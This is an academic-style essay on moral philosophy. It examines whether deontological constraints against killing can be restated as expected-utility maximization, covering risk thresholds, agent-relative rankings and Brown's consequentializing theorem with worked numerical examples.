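# Moral Constraints Under Risk as Expected Utility: Writing the Act into the Outcome

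## Constraints, risk and expected utility

Most people think it wrong to kill an innocent person, and many think it wrong even when the killing would stop others from committing several such killings. Moral philosophers call a prohibition of this second kind a constraint. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights the number by the outcome's probability, and recommends the act with the highest total. The theory leaves open what belongs in an outcome. If the description of an outcome includes the agent's own act, its number can reflect who did the killing as well as how many people died. The theory then need not recommend the option that leads to the fewest killings, which a constraint sometimes forbids.

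In a case from Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, the Mafia will certainly kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth person, and killing the sixth will certainly stop them. A constraint against killing forbids you to kill the sixth, even though five people will then be killed instead of one. Constraints can also apply when much less is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe ought not to break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Philosophers who accept constraints are usually called deontologists. Their opponents, the consequentialists, hold roughly that an act is permissible when no available alternative has a better outcome.

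Even sympathetic readers have found constraints odd. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, asked how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when doing it would minimize the number of equally objectionable acts and would change nothing else of moral relevance. He traced the oddness to what he called maximizing rationality, the idea that if you accept a goal as desirable and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, you should take that option, other things being equal. Philippa Foot had replied to an earlier version of the puzzle that talk of a "better state of affairs" lacks a clear sense when one of the states would come about through injustice. Scheffler answered that the puzzle needs only a count of violations and the modest claim that no violations would be preferable to some. He saw two ways out for defenders of constraints,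 who could show either that constraints fit maximizing rationality after all or that they express a different kind of rationality. Writing the act into the outcome attempts the first. In the case below, Ana maximizes a value that depends partly on whether she herself kills.

### Ana's choice

Attackers are about to kill five people. Ana can save all five, but only by an act that has probability p of killing Ben, a bystander. Her options are to act or to refrain. What happens if she acts depends on something outside her control, such as whether Ben is standing in the way. Decision theorists call such a condition a state of the world, and an option and a state together determine an outcome.

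An outcome here, as in Lazar's *Duty and Doubt*, is a full description of the world and its history, including the fact that the agent performed the act in question. So an outcome in which five people survive and Ana kills Ben differs from one in which the five survive and a falling tree kills Ben. An option's prospect is the set of its possible outcomes with their probabilities.

Now put in some utilities. Saving the five has utility 50, Ana's killing Ben costs 1,000, and refraining has utility 0.

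| | Ben is in the way (probability p) | Ben is out of the way (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana acts | The five survive, Ana kills Ben: −950 | The five survive, Ana kills nobody: 50 |
| Ana refrains | The five die, Ana kills nobody: 0 | The five die, Ana kills nobody: 0 |

The expected utility of an option A is the sum, over its possible outcomes O, of each outcome's probability if the agent chooses A times its utility:

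EU(A) = Σ P(O if A) × U(O)

For Ana's act this comes to (1 − p) × 50 + p × (−950), which simplifies to 50 − 1,000p. At p = 0.01 the act's expected utility is 40, so she ought to do it. At p = 1 its expected utility is −950, so she ought to refrain. The two options tie at p = 0.05.

Multiplying utilities by probabilities takes account of how good or bad each outcome would be, which Ana would ignore if she simply did whatever was most likely to turn out right. Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through with numbers, shows why this matters. Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Drug A is certain not to be the best choice, yet she plainly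 ought to prescribe it. With utilities of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, A has an expected utility of 90, and B and C have 0 each. Ana is in a similar position at p = 0.3. She would probably save five people and harm no one, but the expected utility of the act is −250.

These verdicts are about what the agent ought to do given her beliefs or evidence. If Ben is in fact a mile away, there is another sense in which Ana ought to act whatever her evidence suggests, but she cannot use such advice.

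### Where the utilities come from

On one common view, the figure of 1,000 does not measure how bad it is for Ana to kill Ben. This view rests on mathematical results called representation theorems. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, they prove that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then there are utilities (and, in some versions, probabilities too) such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. One condition is transitivity: an agent who prefers x to y and y to z must prefer x to z. The theorems also apply to morality if verdicts about what is permissible replace preferences.

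If a moral theory permits Ana to act when the risk to Ben is below one in twenty and forbids it when the risk is higher, we can derive utilities from those verdicts. We assign 0 to refraining and 50 to saving the five without killing anyone. These two values are arbitrary, like the two fixed points of a temperature scale. If x is the utility of the remaining outcome, where the five survive and Ana kills Ben, then the options tie at a risk of one in twenty when 0.95 × 50 + 0.05x = 0, so x is −950. The killing therefore lowers the utility of saving the five by 1,000, because the theory's verdict changes at a risk of 5%. A more lenient theory, whose verdict changes at a risk of one in two, gives x = −50, so the killing lowers the utility by only 100.

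Both theories rank the three outcomes in the same order, so they agree in every case where Ana knows whether Ben is in the way. They disagree only under risk. A restatement that works when outcomes are certain may therefore leave a good deal unsettled, because verdicts about certainties fix only the order of the utilities, and verdicts about risks are needed to fix their relative spacing. Only that order and spacing matter, so multiplying every utility by ten and then adding seven would leave all of Ana's verdicts unchanged.

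None of this explains why the theory gives its verdicts. Its defenders might appeal to Ben's rights, or to God's commands. The representation is accurate as long as it gives the same verdicts, even if utility plays no part in the theory's own justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* records a parallel objection about people. Being representable by a utility function is different from having one, and the same agent can also be represented, for instance, as someone who fails to maximize expected utility and whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

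Decision theorists disagree about what utility is. Realists, in Thoma's terms, take it to be a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, while constructivists take it to be a convenient summary of preferences. Lazar finds the constructivist position useless for ethics. If the utilities come from the choices, they cannot guide the choices, and the conditions demand little more than consistency, so even a moral monster could satisfy them. He keeps the formula without the theorem and takes utilities to measure how strongly reasons support an outcome. The deontologist has to supply these utilities by moral argument. On his approach the 1,000 is an input to Ana's deliberation, whereas for the constructivist it is an output. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the objection that the number explains nothing is much stronger against the constructivist.

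### How much risk is too much

Agents hardly ever know what their acts will do. If they always knew, a deontologist could say that killing Ben is wrong, with nothing to weigh, and ignore risk and expected utility. But people who drive to the shops for chocolate impose a small risk of death on everyone they pass, and almost any act might, for all the agent can tell, break a forgotten promise. So anyone who accepts a constraint against killing also needs a view about acts that might kill.

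Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three such views on behalf of the absolutist, who thinks that no benefit could justify a violation. On the first, any chance of a violation makes an act wrong, so driving is wrong, and so is nearly everything else. On the second, the constraint applies only when a violation is certain, so it almost never applies, and Ana may act at p = 0.999 if enough lives are at stake. The remaining view is that the benefits count only when the probability of a violation is below some threshold t.

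A probability threshold is a natural solution, and criminal courts appear to use something like one, but it is hard to see why the threshold should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) conceded that risky acts pose serious problems for a theory built on rights. He noticed that mining or running trains may endanger a passer-by at least as much as forced Russian roulette with one bullet and enough chambers, although only the roulette seems impermissible. He considered lowering the permissible probability as the harm gets worse, so that an act violates someone's rights once its expected harm to that person reaches a fixed value.

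Combining risks creates a worse difficulty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers on separate slopes, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead, which is permissible if he means to kill and absolutely wrong if he is oblivious. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance that someone you shoot is oblivious, and each skier has an independent 3% chance of being oblivious. Shooting just one is then permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one is oblivious is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%. If the deontologist judges each shot separately and ignores the pair, it is permissible to kill the two skiers with two bullets but wrong to kill them with one bullet that hits both, which is hard to believe.

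David Enoch and two co-authors proposed applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. This resolves the skiers case but has odd implications elsewhere. Huemer objected that it favours exposing a whole crowd to risks just below the threshold over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if someone in the crowd is almost sure to be harmed.

Expected utility does better here, at least if the utilities of separate rescues and separate killings simply add up. Suppose Ana faces her choice twice, with a different bystander and a 3% risk each time. Each act has an expected utility of 20 and the two together have 40, so judging the acts separately doesn't conflict with judging them together. The 5% risk at which her options tied depended on the size of the benefit and was not a fixed limit. If ten people were in danger and saving them had a utility of 100, the tie would move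 to 10%.

If every life saved adds another 10, saving more than a hundred people outweighs killing Ben for certain. Some deontologists accept this, since they believe that constraints give way when enough is at stake. For absolutists, who do not, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty describes a remedy, which is to cap the utility of saving lives. If no number of lives saved is worth more than 100 and killing Ben still subtracts 1,000, Ana may never kill him for certain, though she may run a risk of up to 10% of killing him when enough people are in danger. The cap also has awkward effects, such as extreme caution about risks once the total is already close to it.

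All of these calculations depend on attaching the 1,000 to Ana's killing Ben. If the outcomes recorded only how many people die, one death would be better than five, and Ana would have to act even at p = 1. So the constraint enters through the description of the outcome. That description might deliver the right verdicts but misstate why killing Ben is wrong, or it might give Ana aims that change from one day to the next. Also, if an outcome may include any feature of the act that produced it, perhaps every pattern of choice maximizes some utility function. It would then be unclear what expected utility theory still rules out, whether for Ana or for the advanced AI systems that some writers expect to obey it.

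## How a constraint is written into the description of outcomes

Suppose Ana knows that Ben is in the way, so that p = 1. If she acts, she kills Ben and the five survive. If she refrains, the attackers kill the five. A deontologist who accepts a constraint against killing forbids her to act. To restate that theory as one that ranks outcomes, we need a ranking that puts the outcome of her refraining first and also gives the right verdicts on everyone else's choices. Philosophers call this exercise consequentializing, and the outcome-ranking theory it produces the counterpart of the original.

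### Putting the act into the outcome

A consequentialist can count an act as part of its own outcome, so that the outcome includes Ana's killing Ben. Utilitarians tend to count only what the act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the broader kind of outcome is now standard.

James Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, made this into a general recipe, which is to find the features of acts on which a theory's verdicts depend and count them as features of outcomes. If lying is wrong, outcomes in which someone lies rank lower. If it matters whether Ben agreed to the risk, the description of the outcome includes whether he did.

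In some cases this is all we need. Suppose the five are threatened by a flood rather than by a group of attackers. If one killing is worse than five drownings, Ana's killing Ben has the worse outcome, and she ought to refrain. Mark Schroeder (2007) points out in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* that a consequentialist can forbid committing one murder to prevent two deaths just by holding that one murder is worse than two deaths. Whether murder is plausibly that bad is a separate question.

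### Why "killings are bad" is not enough

If attackers will kill five people unless Ana kills Ben, both of her options lead to killings. If each killing lowers the value of an outcome by k, killing Ben lowers it by k and refraining lowers it by 5k. Ana must therefore kill Ben however large k is, and a larger k only strengthens the case for killing him.

Nozick called a theory of this sort a "utilitarianism of rights". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, it makes the non-violation of rights part of the good to be maximized. Even if the non-violation of rights is the only good in such a theory, it still requires Ana to violate Ben's right not to be killed, because otherwise there will be five violations.

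Counting Ana's killings as worse than other people's doesn't put everyone under the same constraint. If one killing by Ana is as bad as ten by anyone else, she ought to refrain, but a stranger who could stop her only by killing someone would have to do it. Schroeder gives the example of Franz, Hans and Jens, each of whom could prevent the other two from murdering by committing a murder himself. None of them should, and we can't explain why by counting one man's murders as worse than the others'.

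Howard shows that a single ranking cannot deliver all three verdicts. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans kills, and J&F for the outcome in which Jens and Franz both do. If Hans ought not to kill, J&F must be better than H. If Jens ought not to kill, H&F must be better than J. And adding a killing always makes things worse, so J is better than J&F and H is better than H&F. Put these together, with ">" for "is better than":

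J > J&F > H > H&F > J

So J is better than itself, which is impossible.

### A ranking for each agent

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested a solution in 1982. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, credits him with the first consequentialist theory in which the correct ranking of outcomes depends on who ranks them. Sen called this evaluator relativity. He asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, gives a more formal description in which a consequence-based morality gives each agent a function to maximize and is evaluator-relative if different agents get different functions.

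We can write all these functions as one by giving numbers to pairs, each made up of a world and an agent. Let D(w) be how many of the six people (Ben and the five) die in world w, and let kᵢ(w) be how many people agent i kills in w. Then take

U(w, i) = 50 − 10 × D(w) − 990 × kᵢ(w)

Every death lowers each agent's utility by 10, whoever causes it, and each killing lowers the killer's own utility by a further 990. The 50 at the front only keeps Ana's numbers the same as before. We assume each attacker would kill one of the five.

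| | Ana kills Ben, the five survive | The attackers kill the five, Ben survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −950 | 0 |
| A bystander | 40 | 0 |
| One of the attackers | 40 | −990 |

Ana ought to refrain, because 0 is more than −950. The bystander ranks the options the other way round, but the two rankings don't contradict each other, because −950 and 40 are the values of different pairs. Hammerton stresses that we judge each act by the ranking of the person who performs it, so everyone, including the bystander, can agree that Ana was right to refrain, even if things would have gone better from their own position had she not.

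The extra 990 represents the constraint, which still gives way when Ana can save more than a hundred people. If the constraint is absolute, a killing by the agent must be worse, relative to that agent, than any number of killings by others. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, restated roughly as the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. This works when outcomes are certain, but under risk it brings back the paralysis Huemer described, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

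A theory that gives each agent a separate ranking can assign those rankings arbitrarily. Regan imagines a theory that requires Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value energy-intensive activities, though nothing about the two men explains the difference. Our formula avoids this because it depends on the agent only through what the agent does. If Ana and an attacker swapped roles, they would swap numbers. A world paired with an individual is often called a centered world, and Dreier has explored assigning value to such pairs or to similar objects. A constraint that forbids Ana to kill now, even to stop herself from killing later, would require adding a time to the pair.

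The numbers in Ana's row are harder to interpret. They can't measure what is good for Ana. In one of Hammerton's examples, a murderer will kill Azra and another innocent person unless Azra kills a third. Killing would be better for Azra, because she would otherwise die, but a deontologist has to rank it below not killing, relative to Azra.

Sen explained the idea by analogy with looking at a mountain. Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective. Regan was not persuaded. The two observers can both be right because different patterns of light reach them, but a father and a stranger who disagree about how bad it is that the father's son broke his leg are judging the same broken leg. Regan could understand the claim that the father ought to care more, but he thought it was a different idea from Sen's.

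Schroeder argues that if "good-relative-to" is just a label for whatever relation produces the right verdicts, we could equally call it "orange-relative-to". A theory on which everyone ought to maximize what is orange relative to them has little appeal. So anyone who hopes to keep the appeal of consequentialism needs some understanding of the relation that doesn't come from those verdicts. The most common suggestion, which is close to the idea that Regan set aside, is that one outcome ranks above another relative to Ana when she ought to prefer it. We do have opinions about what people ought to prefer. For example, most of us think that parents may, and perhaps should, prefer their own children's safety to the safety of other people's children.

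### Building the ranking

The quickest way to get a ranking is to copy it from the theory's verdicts, a method Douglas Portmore calls the Footian Procedure. In each choice, the outcome of every act that the theory permits ranks above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. If the theory treats some acts as morally better than others, their outcomes rank higher by the same degree. In Ana's case, the procedure ranks her killing Ben below her refraining solely because the theory forbids the killing, so we needn't have any opinion about which outcome she should prefer. Whenever the procedure can be applied, the result is guaranteed to match the original theory, but Campbell Brown has argued that the structure of some theories makes it impossible to apply.

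Portmore's other method, the Coherentist Procedure, treats opinions about what we ought to prefer as independent evidence. It keeps fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another exactly when its outcome ranks higher, and allows everything else to be revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which it is morally better for you to turn your daughter in to the police than to protect her. If you also think you ought to prefer the outcome in which she goes free, you have to revise one of these judgements, possibly the moral one.

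Under this method, we ask whether Ana ought to prefer that the attackers kill five people rather than that she kill one. A defender of the constraint can answer that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that Ana should blame herself more for killing Ben than for letting others kill. That reason does not presuppose that killing Ben is wrong, so it can support the verdict instead of merely copying it. But anyone who can't honestly accept the preference will have to give up the constraint. The Coherentist Procedure can therefore produce a counterpart that disagrees with the original theory, whereas critics are more likely to call the Footian Procedure a gimmick.

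### What people want it for

Which method to use depends on why you are consequentializing. Sen and Portmore want to improve consequentialism. They find something compelling in it, perhaps the thought that preferring the worse of two states of affairs is always a mistake, which Philippa Foot said haunts us. But they also want to avoid the conclusion that Ana should kill Ben. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore offers a theory he calls Kantsequentialism. On this theory, we owe people respect, so we ought to rank outcomes in which we treat someone as a mere means below outcomes in which we don't, and the ranking then determines which acts are right. People with this aim can accept losing a few deontological verdicts if the theory as a whole is more attractive.

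Benjamin Sachs has pointed out that once someone has worked out which outcomes Ana ought to prefer, a deontologist can accept that ranking and agree that Ana may always do what leads to the outcome she ought to prefer. To make the compelling idea distinctive to their view, consequentializers have to add that the act is right because of the preference. This claim about explanation is much more contentious than a claim about which acts are right.

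Dreier and Jennie Louise draw a different conclusion. They think that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible case, and that two theories with all the same verdicts differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. If so, it hardly matters whether we call a theory consequentialist. We could similarly turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. For Dreier, the important contrast is between theories that give everyone the same aims and theories that don't.

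A case of Frank Jackson's gives a reason to doubt that this is all notation. Wonderful things will happen if a man raises both arms, and dreadful things if he raises only his left. If he raises neither, or only his right, the results will be acceptable. He is free to raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he will not in fact raise the right. Some theories forbid him to raise his left arm, because the outcome would be dreadful. Others require it, because it is part of the best thing he could do. These theories can agree about how good every outcome is and still disagree about what he ought to do, so "has the top-ranked outcome" and "ought to be done" do not seem to be two names for the same thing.

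Lazar has a more practical purpose, which is to use decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that his interest in consequentializing is "purely instrumental". He starts with a deontological theory's verdicts about cases where the agent knows all the facts, restates them as a ranking of outcomes, and uses the result to work out what the theory should require under risk. He doesn't mind if the restatement gives the wrong reason why killing Ben is wrong. But he needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order, to settle what Ana should do at p = 0.03.

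Colyvan, Cox and Steele, in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), asked whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. They found that some plausible versions of rival moral theories fit standard decision theory and others fit less easily. They concluded that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist but may not be ethically neutral. They also worried that a model might give the right answers but lose the motivation behind them. Daniel Nolan, in *What Would Lewis Do?*, treats the wider question of how to combine decision theory with non-consequentialist ethics as open. Jackson and Smith see a very serious problem here, while Colyvan, Cox and Steele are more hopeful.

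### Doing without agent-relative value

Several philosophers have tried to get the constraint without giving Ana and the bystander different standards of value. Our table assumes that the bystander should prefer Ana to kill Ben, since fewer people die. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, thinks a deontologist can deny this. Perhaps everyone should oppose Ana's killing Ben, and a bystander who can stop her should do so, even though the five will then die. Everyone could share the aim that no one kills in order to prevent more killings by others. Such a theory also avoids the complaint that Ana is only trying to keep her own hands clean, because people who would not be doing the killing object to it just as much.

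Kieran Setiya has argued for a similar view. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) reports his view that, in general, if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anybody else to do so either. *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) sets out the two claims he takes consequentialism to combine: you should do one of the available acts whose consequences you should prefer, and which consequences you should prefer doesn't depend on which person in them is you. A consequentialist in this sense can refuse to kill one person to save five.

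To turn this into numbers, we could replace the agent's own killings in the formula with killings that anyone commits to prevent other killings. Ana's killing Ben is then worth −950 to everybody. But Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, supposes that Tom and Mary are each about to commit a preventive killing, and that you can stop them only by committing one yourself. If we must minimize preventive killings, you ought to kill, so the old problem returns. We could add a special penalty for killings that prevent preventive killings, but the problem would recur at the next level, and so on without end.

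Dougherty also describes a ranking that compares the killings directly. If one killing would prevent two others, the outcome with the one is, other things being equal, worse than the outcome with the two. He doesn't believe this, but he doesn't find it absurd. Hammerton considers a similar rule, which gives priority to stopping whichever killing would prevent the rest. It handles the case of Tom and Mary, but he objects with a case in which neither killing would prevent the other. You and Ethel both want Joe dead, you share a car, and whoever finds the keys tomorrow will drive to Joe and kill him. Tonight you decide where to leave the keys. Hammerton thinks a deontologist must tell you to make sure that you are not the killer, but a rule about preventive killings doesn't apply here.

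That verdict is open to dispute, though. A constraint forbids killing even to prevent more killings. In the car case there will be one killing either way, and leaving keys on a table is not a killing, so someone could accept the constraint and still think it makes no difference where you leave the keys. The car case is stronger against a deontologist who also thinks that people must take special care not to become killers. In *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, Cox and Hammerton (2021) make a related objection, that Setiya's theory fails to capture some features of constraints.

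Howard changes what counts as an outcome and leaves the bystander's preferences alone. He starts from the fact that people choose between outcomes as they conceive of them. If Lois Lane needs rescuing and can make only one phone call, she should call Superman rather than Clark Kent, because she doesn't know they are the same man. Thinking of something in the first person is also a distinctive way of conceiving of it. Ana faces the outcome "I kill Ben". Nobody else can face that outcome in quite that form, and the bystander faces only "Ana kills Ben".

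Howard can now use a single ranking for everyone, with first-person killings at the bottom, two killings by other people above them, and one killing by another person higher still. Franz, Hans and Jens all ought to refrain, and the contradiction disappears because the outcome "I kill" that Hans must avoid is not among Jens's options. On this view, one event can have two values, depending on how someone thinks of it. Howard accepts this and compares outcomes to paintings, which can differ in beauty even when they show the same landscape.

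This is mathematically close to what we had before, because, as Howard says, a function of a world and an agent can always be rewritten as a function of a single, more complicated object that includes the agent. But the change lets him use an ordinary notion of "better" without having to explain "better relative to Ana".

Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, keeps the outcomes and their values the same for everyone. Agents differ only in which outcomes they must answer for. He compares moral agents to managers in a firm who each look after one client account. The money all belongs to the firm, and a dollar is worth the same in every account, but a manager may not run up losses in her own account to prevent larger losses in a colleague's. If each killing has disvalue v, Ana's killing Ben puts −v on her account,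 while the attackers' killings put −5v on theirs. She may also lose some amount, always less than v, if she fails to try permissible means, such as warning the attackers or reasoning with them. She therefore does best by her own account if she tries those means and doesn't kill.

Ana's balance still depends on both the world and whose account it is, so anyone who calculates with it will end up with another function of pairs. Schuessler disagrees with Sen about what the numbers mean, but Dougherty's disagreement with Sen goes further because it affects whether a bystander who could stop Ana from killing Ben ought to do so.

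## Which moral theories can be represented as maximizing

Dreier and Louise think that every plausible moral theory has a counterpart that ranks outcomes. Whether they are right depends on what we require of the ranking. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) defined consequentialism so that as many theories as possible would qualify, then proved that some familiar ones still don't.

### Brown's theorem

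In Brown's model, a possible world is a complete way things might be, including everybody's acts. An agent faces a finite set of worlds, one for each thing she could do. The model represents a moral theory by a rightness function, R. For any agent i and any set A she might face, Rᵢ(A) contains the worlds in A that the theory permits her to bring about. The function leaves out the theory's reasons for its verdicts. It also leaves out probabilities, because Brown considers only what is right given the facts.

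A theory maximizes a ranking if, in every choice, it permits exactly those available worlds that rank at least as high as all the others. The ranking must be transitive, and it must also be complete, so that of any two worlds either one ranks above the other or they tie. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if it maximizes exactly one such ranking. He requires exactly one because consequentialists tell us to maximize "the good", and he takes this phrase to name whatever we all ought to maximize. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" similarly, to name whatever substance burning bodies release. No such substance exists, so there is no phlogiston. Likewise, if a moral theory implies that there is nothing we all ought to maximize, or more than one thing, then on that theory there is no such thing as the good.

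Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Two agents who face the same worlds have the same permissible options.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so an agent always has a permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one of an agent's choices, then y is wrong in all of her choices where x is available.

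A theory that maximizes a single ranking meets all three conditions. The ranking is the same for every agent, a finite set always has a top-ranked member, and if x ranks above y, then y can't be at the top of any set that contains x.

To prove the converse, we take a theory that meets the conditions and build a ranking from its verdicts about pairs. Let y rank at least as high as x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one member of every pair is permissible, so the ranking is complete.

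Transitivity is harder to prove. Suppose y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then in a choice between x and z, x is right and z is wrong. By dominance, z is still wrong when all three are available. If y were right in that larger choice, then by dominance z would be wrong in a choice between y and z, where we have assumed that z is right. So y is also wrong in the larger choice. By the same reasoning x is wrong, because y is right in a choice between x and y. All three options are therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

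The ranking also gives the theory's verdicts about larger sets. If x is right in A, nothing in A ranks above it, because if something did, dominance would make x wrong in A. If x is wrong in A, some other world in A is right, and by dominance x is also wrong when that world is the only alternative, so x ranks below it. Agent neutrality extends the result from one agent to all agents. The ranking is unique, because two rankings that disagree about a pair of worlds give different verdicts when an agent has to choose between them.

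### Satisficing and options

Some people think that requiring the best option is too demanding. Satisficing theories instead permit any option that is good enough. Brown invents one that permits an option if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative, and applies it to two choices.

| World | Total well-being | Verdict when w₁, w₂ and w₃ are available | Verdict when w₁, w₂ and w₄ are available |
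|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Right | Right |
| w₂ | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| w₃ | 120 | Right | Not available |
| w₄ | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

When w₃ is available, an option needs at least 96 to be good enough, so w₂ is wrong. When w₄ replaces w₃, the standard falls to 80 and w₂ becomes right. This violates dominance, because w₂ is wrong in a choice where w₁ is right, yet right in another choice where w₁ is still available. No single ranking can match the verdicts in both choices, because it would have to put w₁ above w₂ to match the first and make them tie to match the second.

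A satisficer might object that she has an ordinary view of the good, namely total well-being, and requires only that we produce enough of it. Brown can agree, because he uses "the good" only for what we ought to maximize.

Many deontologists accept, alongside constraints, that people often have an option either to do what is best overall or to give special weight to someone's interests. Dominance also causes trouble for this feature of ordinary morality. Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism permits an act if it maximizes either everyone's total well-being or the total for everyone except the agent, so it lets people make sacrifices that do more harm than good. Suppose there are only two people, and the agent can give a benefit of 1 to both of them, to the other person alone, or to herself alone. She may benefit both, which gives the highest total, or only the other person, who does equally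 well either way, but she may not benefit only herself. If benefiting both becomes impossible, the remaining options have equal totals, so she may do either, even though benefiting only herself was wrong before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts Sider's theory as a form of act-consequentialism, because the theory judges acts entirely by how their outcomes rank, even though it uses two rankings. That seems a reasonable use of the term. But the second ranking still matters for calculating expected utilities, because an agent with two utility functions needs a further rule for combining them.

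### Rankings that differ between agents

A theory with constraints violates agent neutrality. Suppose Mary and Sally each face a choice between the same two worlds. In one, Mary commits a murder and Sally doesn't, and in the other, Sally commits a murder and Mary doesn't. A constraint against murder requires each of them to choose the world in which the other commits the murder.

The obvious remedy is to rank pairs of a world and an agent, as Sen's followers do. Brown agrees that a theory with constraints can maximize such a ranking, but objects that it will then maximize many of them. Nobody has to choose between a pair that includes Ana and a pair that includes one of the attackers, so if we added a million to all of Ana's utilities and left everyone else's unchanged, the ranking of pairs would change but every verdict would stay the same. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are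 coherent but imply that there are many things to maximize, a different one for each of us. He makes the same objection to a satisficer who lets the value of a world depend on what else is available.

We can still represent Ana's choices. No verdict depends on the comparisons that remain open, and Brown's proof uses agent neutrality only to extend the ranking from one agent to the rest. A theory that meets the other two conditions therefore still gives each agent exactly one ranking, which is all we need. We lose only the idea that everyone ought to maximize the same thing, which Sen had already given up.

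### Can neutral values do the job?

Twenty years before Brown, Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that every moral theory has a counterpart with agent-neutral values. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, explains what they mean by this. They treat a moral theory as a way of sorting acts into a finite number of deontic categories, such as forbidden and permissible. The theory counts as consequentialist if it meets these conditions:

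1. There is a function that assigns values to states of affairs.
2. The deontic category of an act depends only on the act's value.
3. The value of an act depends only on the values and probabilities of its possible consequences.

Oddie and Milne add structural requirements which imply that an act's value is its expected value, and they assume that every consequence has a real-number value. Nair's *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory* lists their other assumptions. There are finitely many agents and times, but possibly infinitely many worlds. An agent at a given world and time has finitely many possible acts, each with finitely many possible outcomes, and there is a single probability distribution over outcomes for each world and time. Oddie and Milne prove that, for any theory, outcomes can be assigned values so that maximizing expected value yields the theory's verdicts.

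One way this could be true even if constraints violate agent neutrality is that Brown's condition applies only when two agents face the same worlds, and perhaps they never do. Brown assumes for simplicity that any agent could face any set of worlds. He concedes that this is unrealistic, and that his condition would have "no bite" if the worlds open to one agent were never open to another. Nair reads Oddie and Milne as denying that agents can genuinely act in cases like Mary and Sally's, and finds this denial implausible.

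Still, once outcomes include acts and their timing, it is at least hard to find two agents who face the same set of outcomes. If Mary and Sally can each murder or refrain whatever the other does, there are four possible worlds, including one in which both murder and one in which neither does. Each agent chooses between two worlds that differ in her own act, while the other's act stays fixed. These pairs can share one world but not two. If instead Mary acts first and thereby settles what Sally will do, Sally can't go back and change Mary's act. In another story Sally acts first, but a full description of a world records who acted first, so the worlds in that story are different ones.

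This helps with some constraints. Franz, Hans and Jens can each prevent two murders by committing one. Hans chooses between a world in which only he kills and a world in which only Franz and Jens do. Franz and Jens face similar choices, and the three choices involve six different worlds. If we rank the worlds with two killings above the worlds with one, all three men ought to refrain. The contradiction in the previous section arose only because we also assumed that an additional killing always makes things worse, which Oddie and Milne do not assume.

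But separate sets of worlds are not enough to guarantee a single ranking, because agents can still share individual worlds. Suppose Ana has promised to spend the evening in the same room as her brother, and he has promised a friend that he will keep away from Ana. There are two rooms, one red and one blue, and Ana and her brother both ought to keep their promises. If both are in the red room, he ought to be in the blue one, so the world where he is in the blue room and she is in the red one ranks higher. In that world, Ana ought to join him in the blue room, and the world where she does ranks higher still. He ought then to be in the red room, and she ought to follow him there, which brings us back to the first world and ranks it above itself.

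Probabilities can remove the circle. If Ana and her brother each have some chance of going to either room, the theory gives each of them one verdict about their whole prospect, and it is easy to find utilities that fit both verdicts. When outcomes are certain, though, act-inclusive descriptions only partly reconcile Brown's theorem with Oddie and Milne's result.

Even where a single ranking exists, it may not order outcomes by how good they are. Ranking two killings above one looks absurd, but Nair sketches a view on which it is less absurd. On this view, someone refrains from murder with clean hands if she would refrain even if nobody stopped her and even if important goods were at stake. If refraining with clean hands is valuable enough, a world in which Hans does so might be better despite the additional killing.

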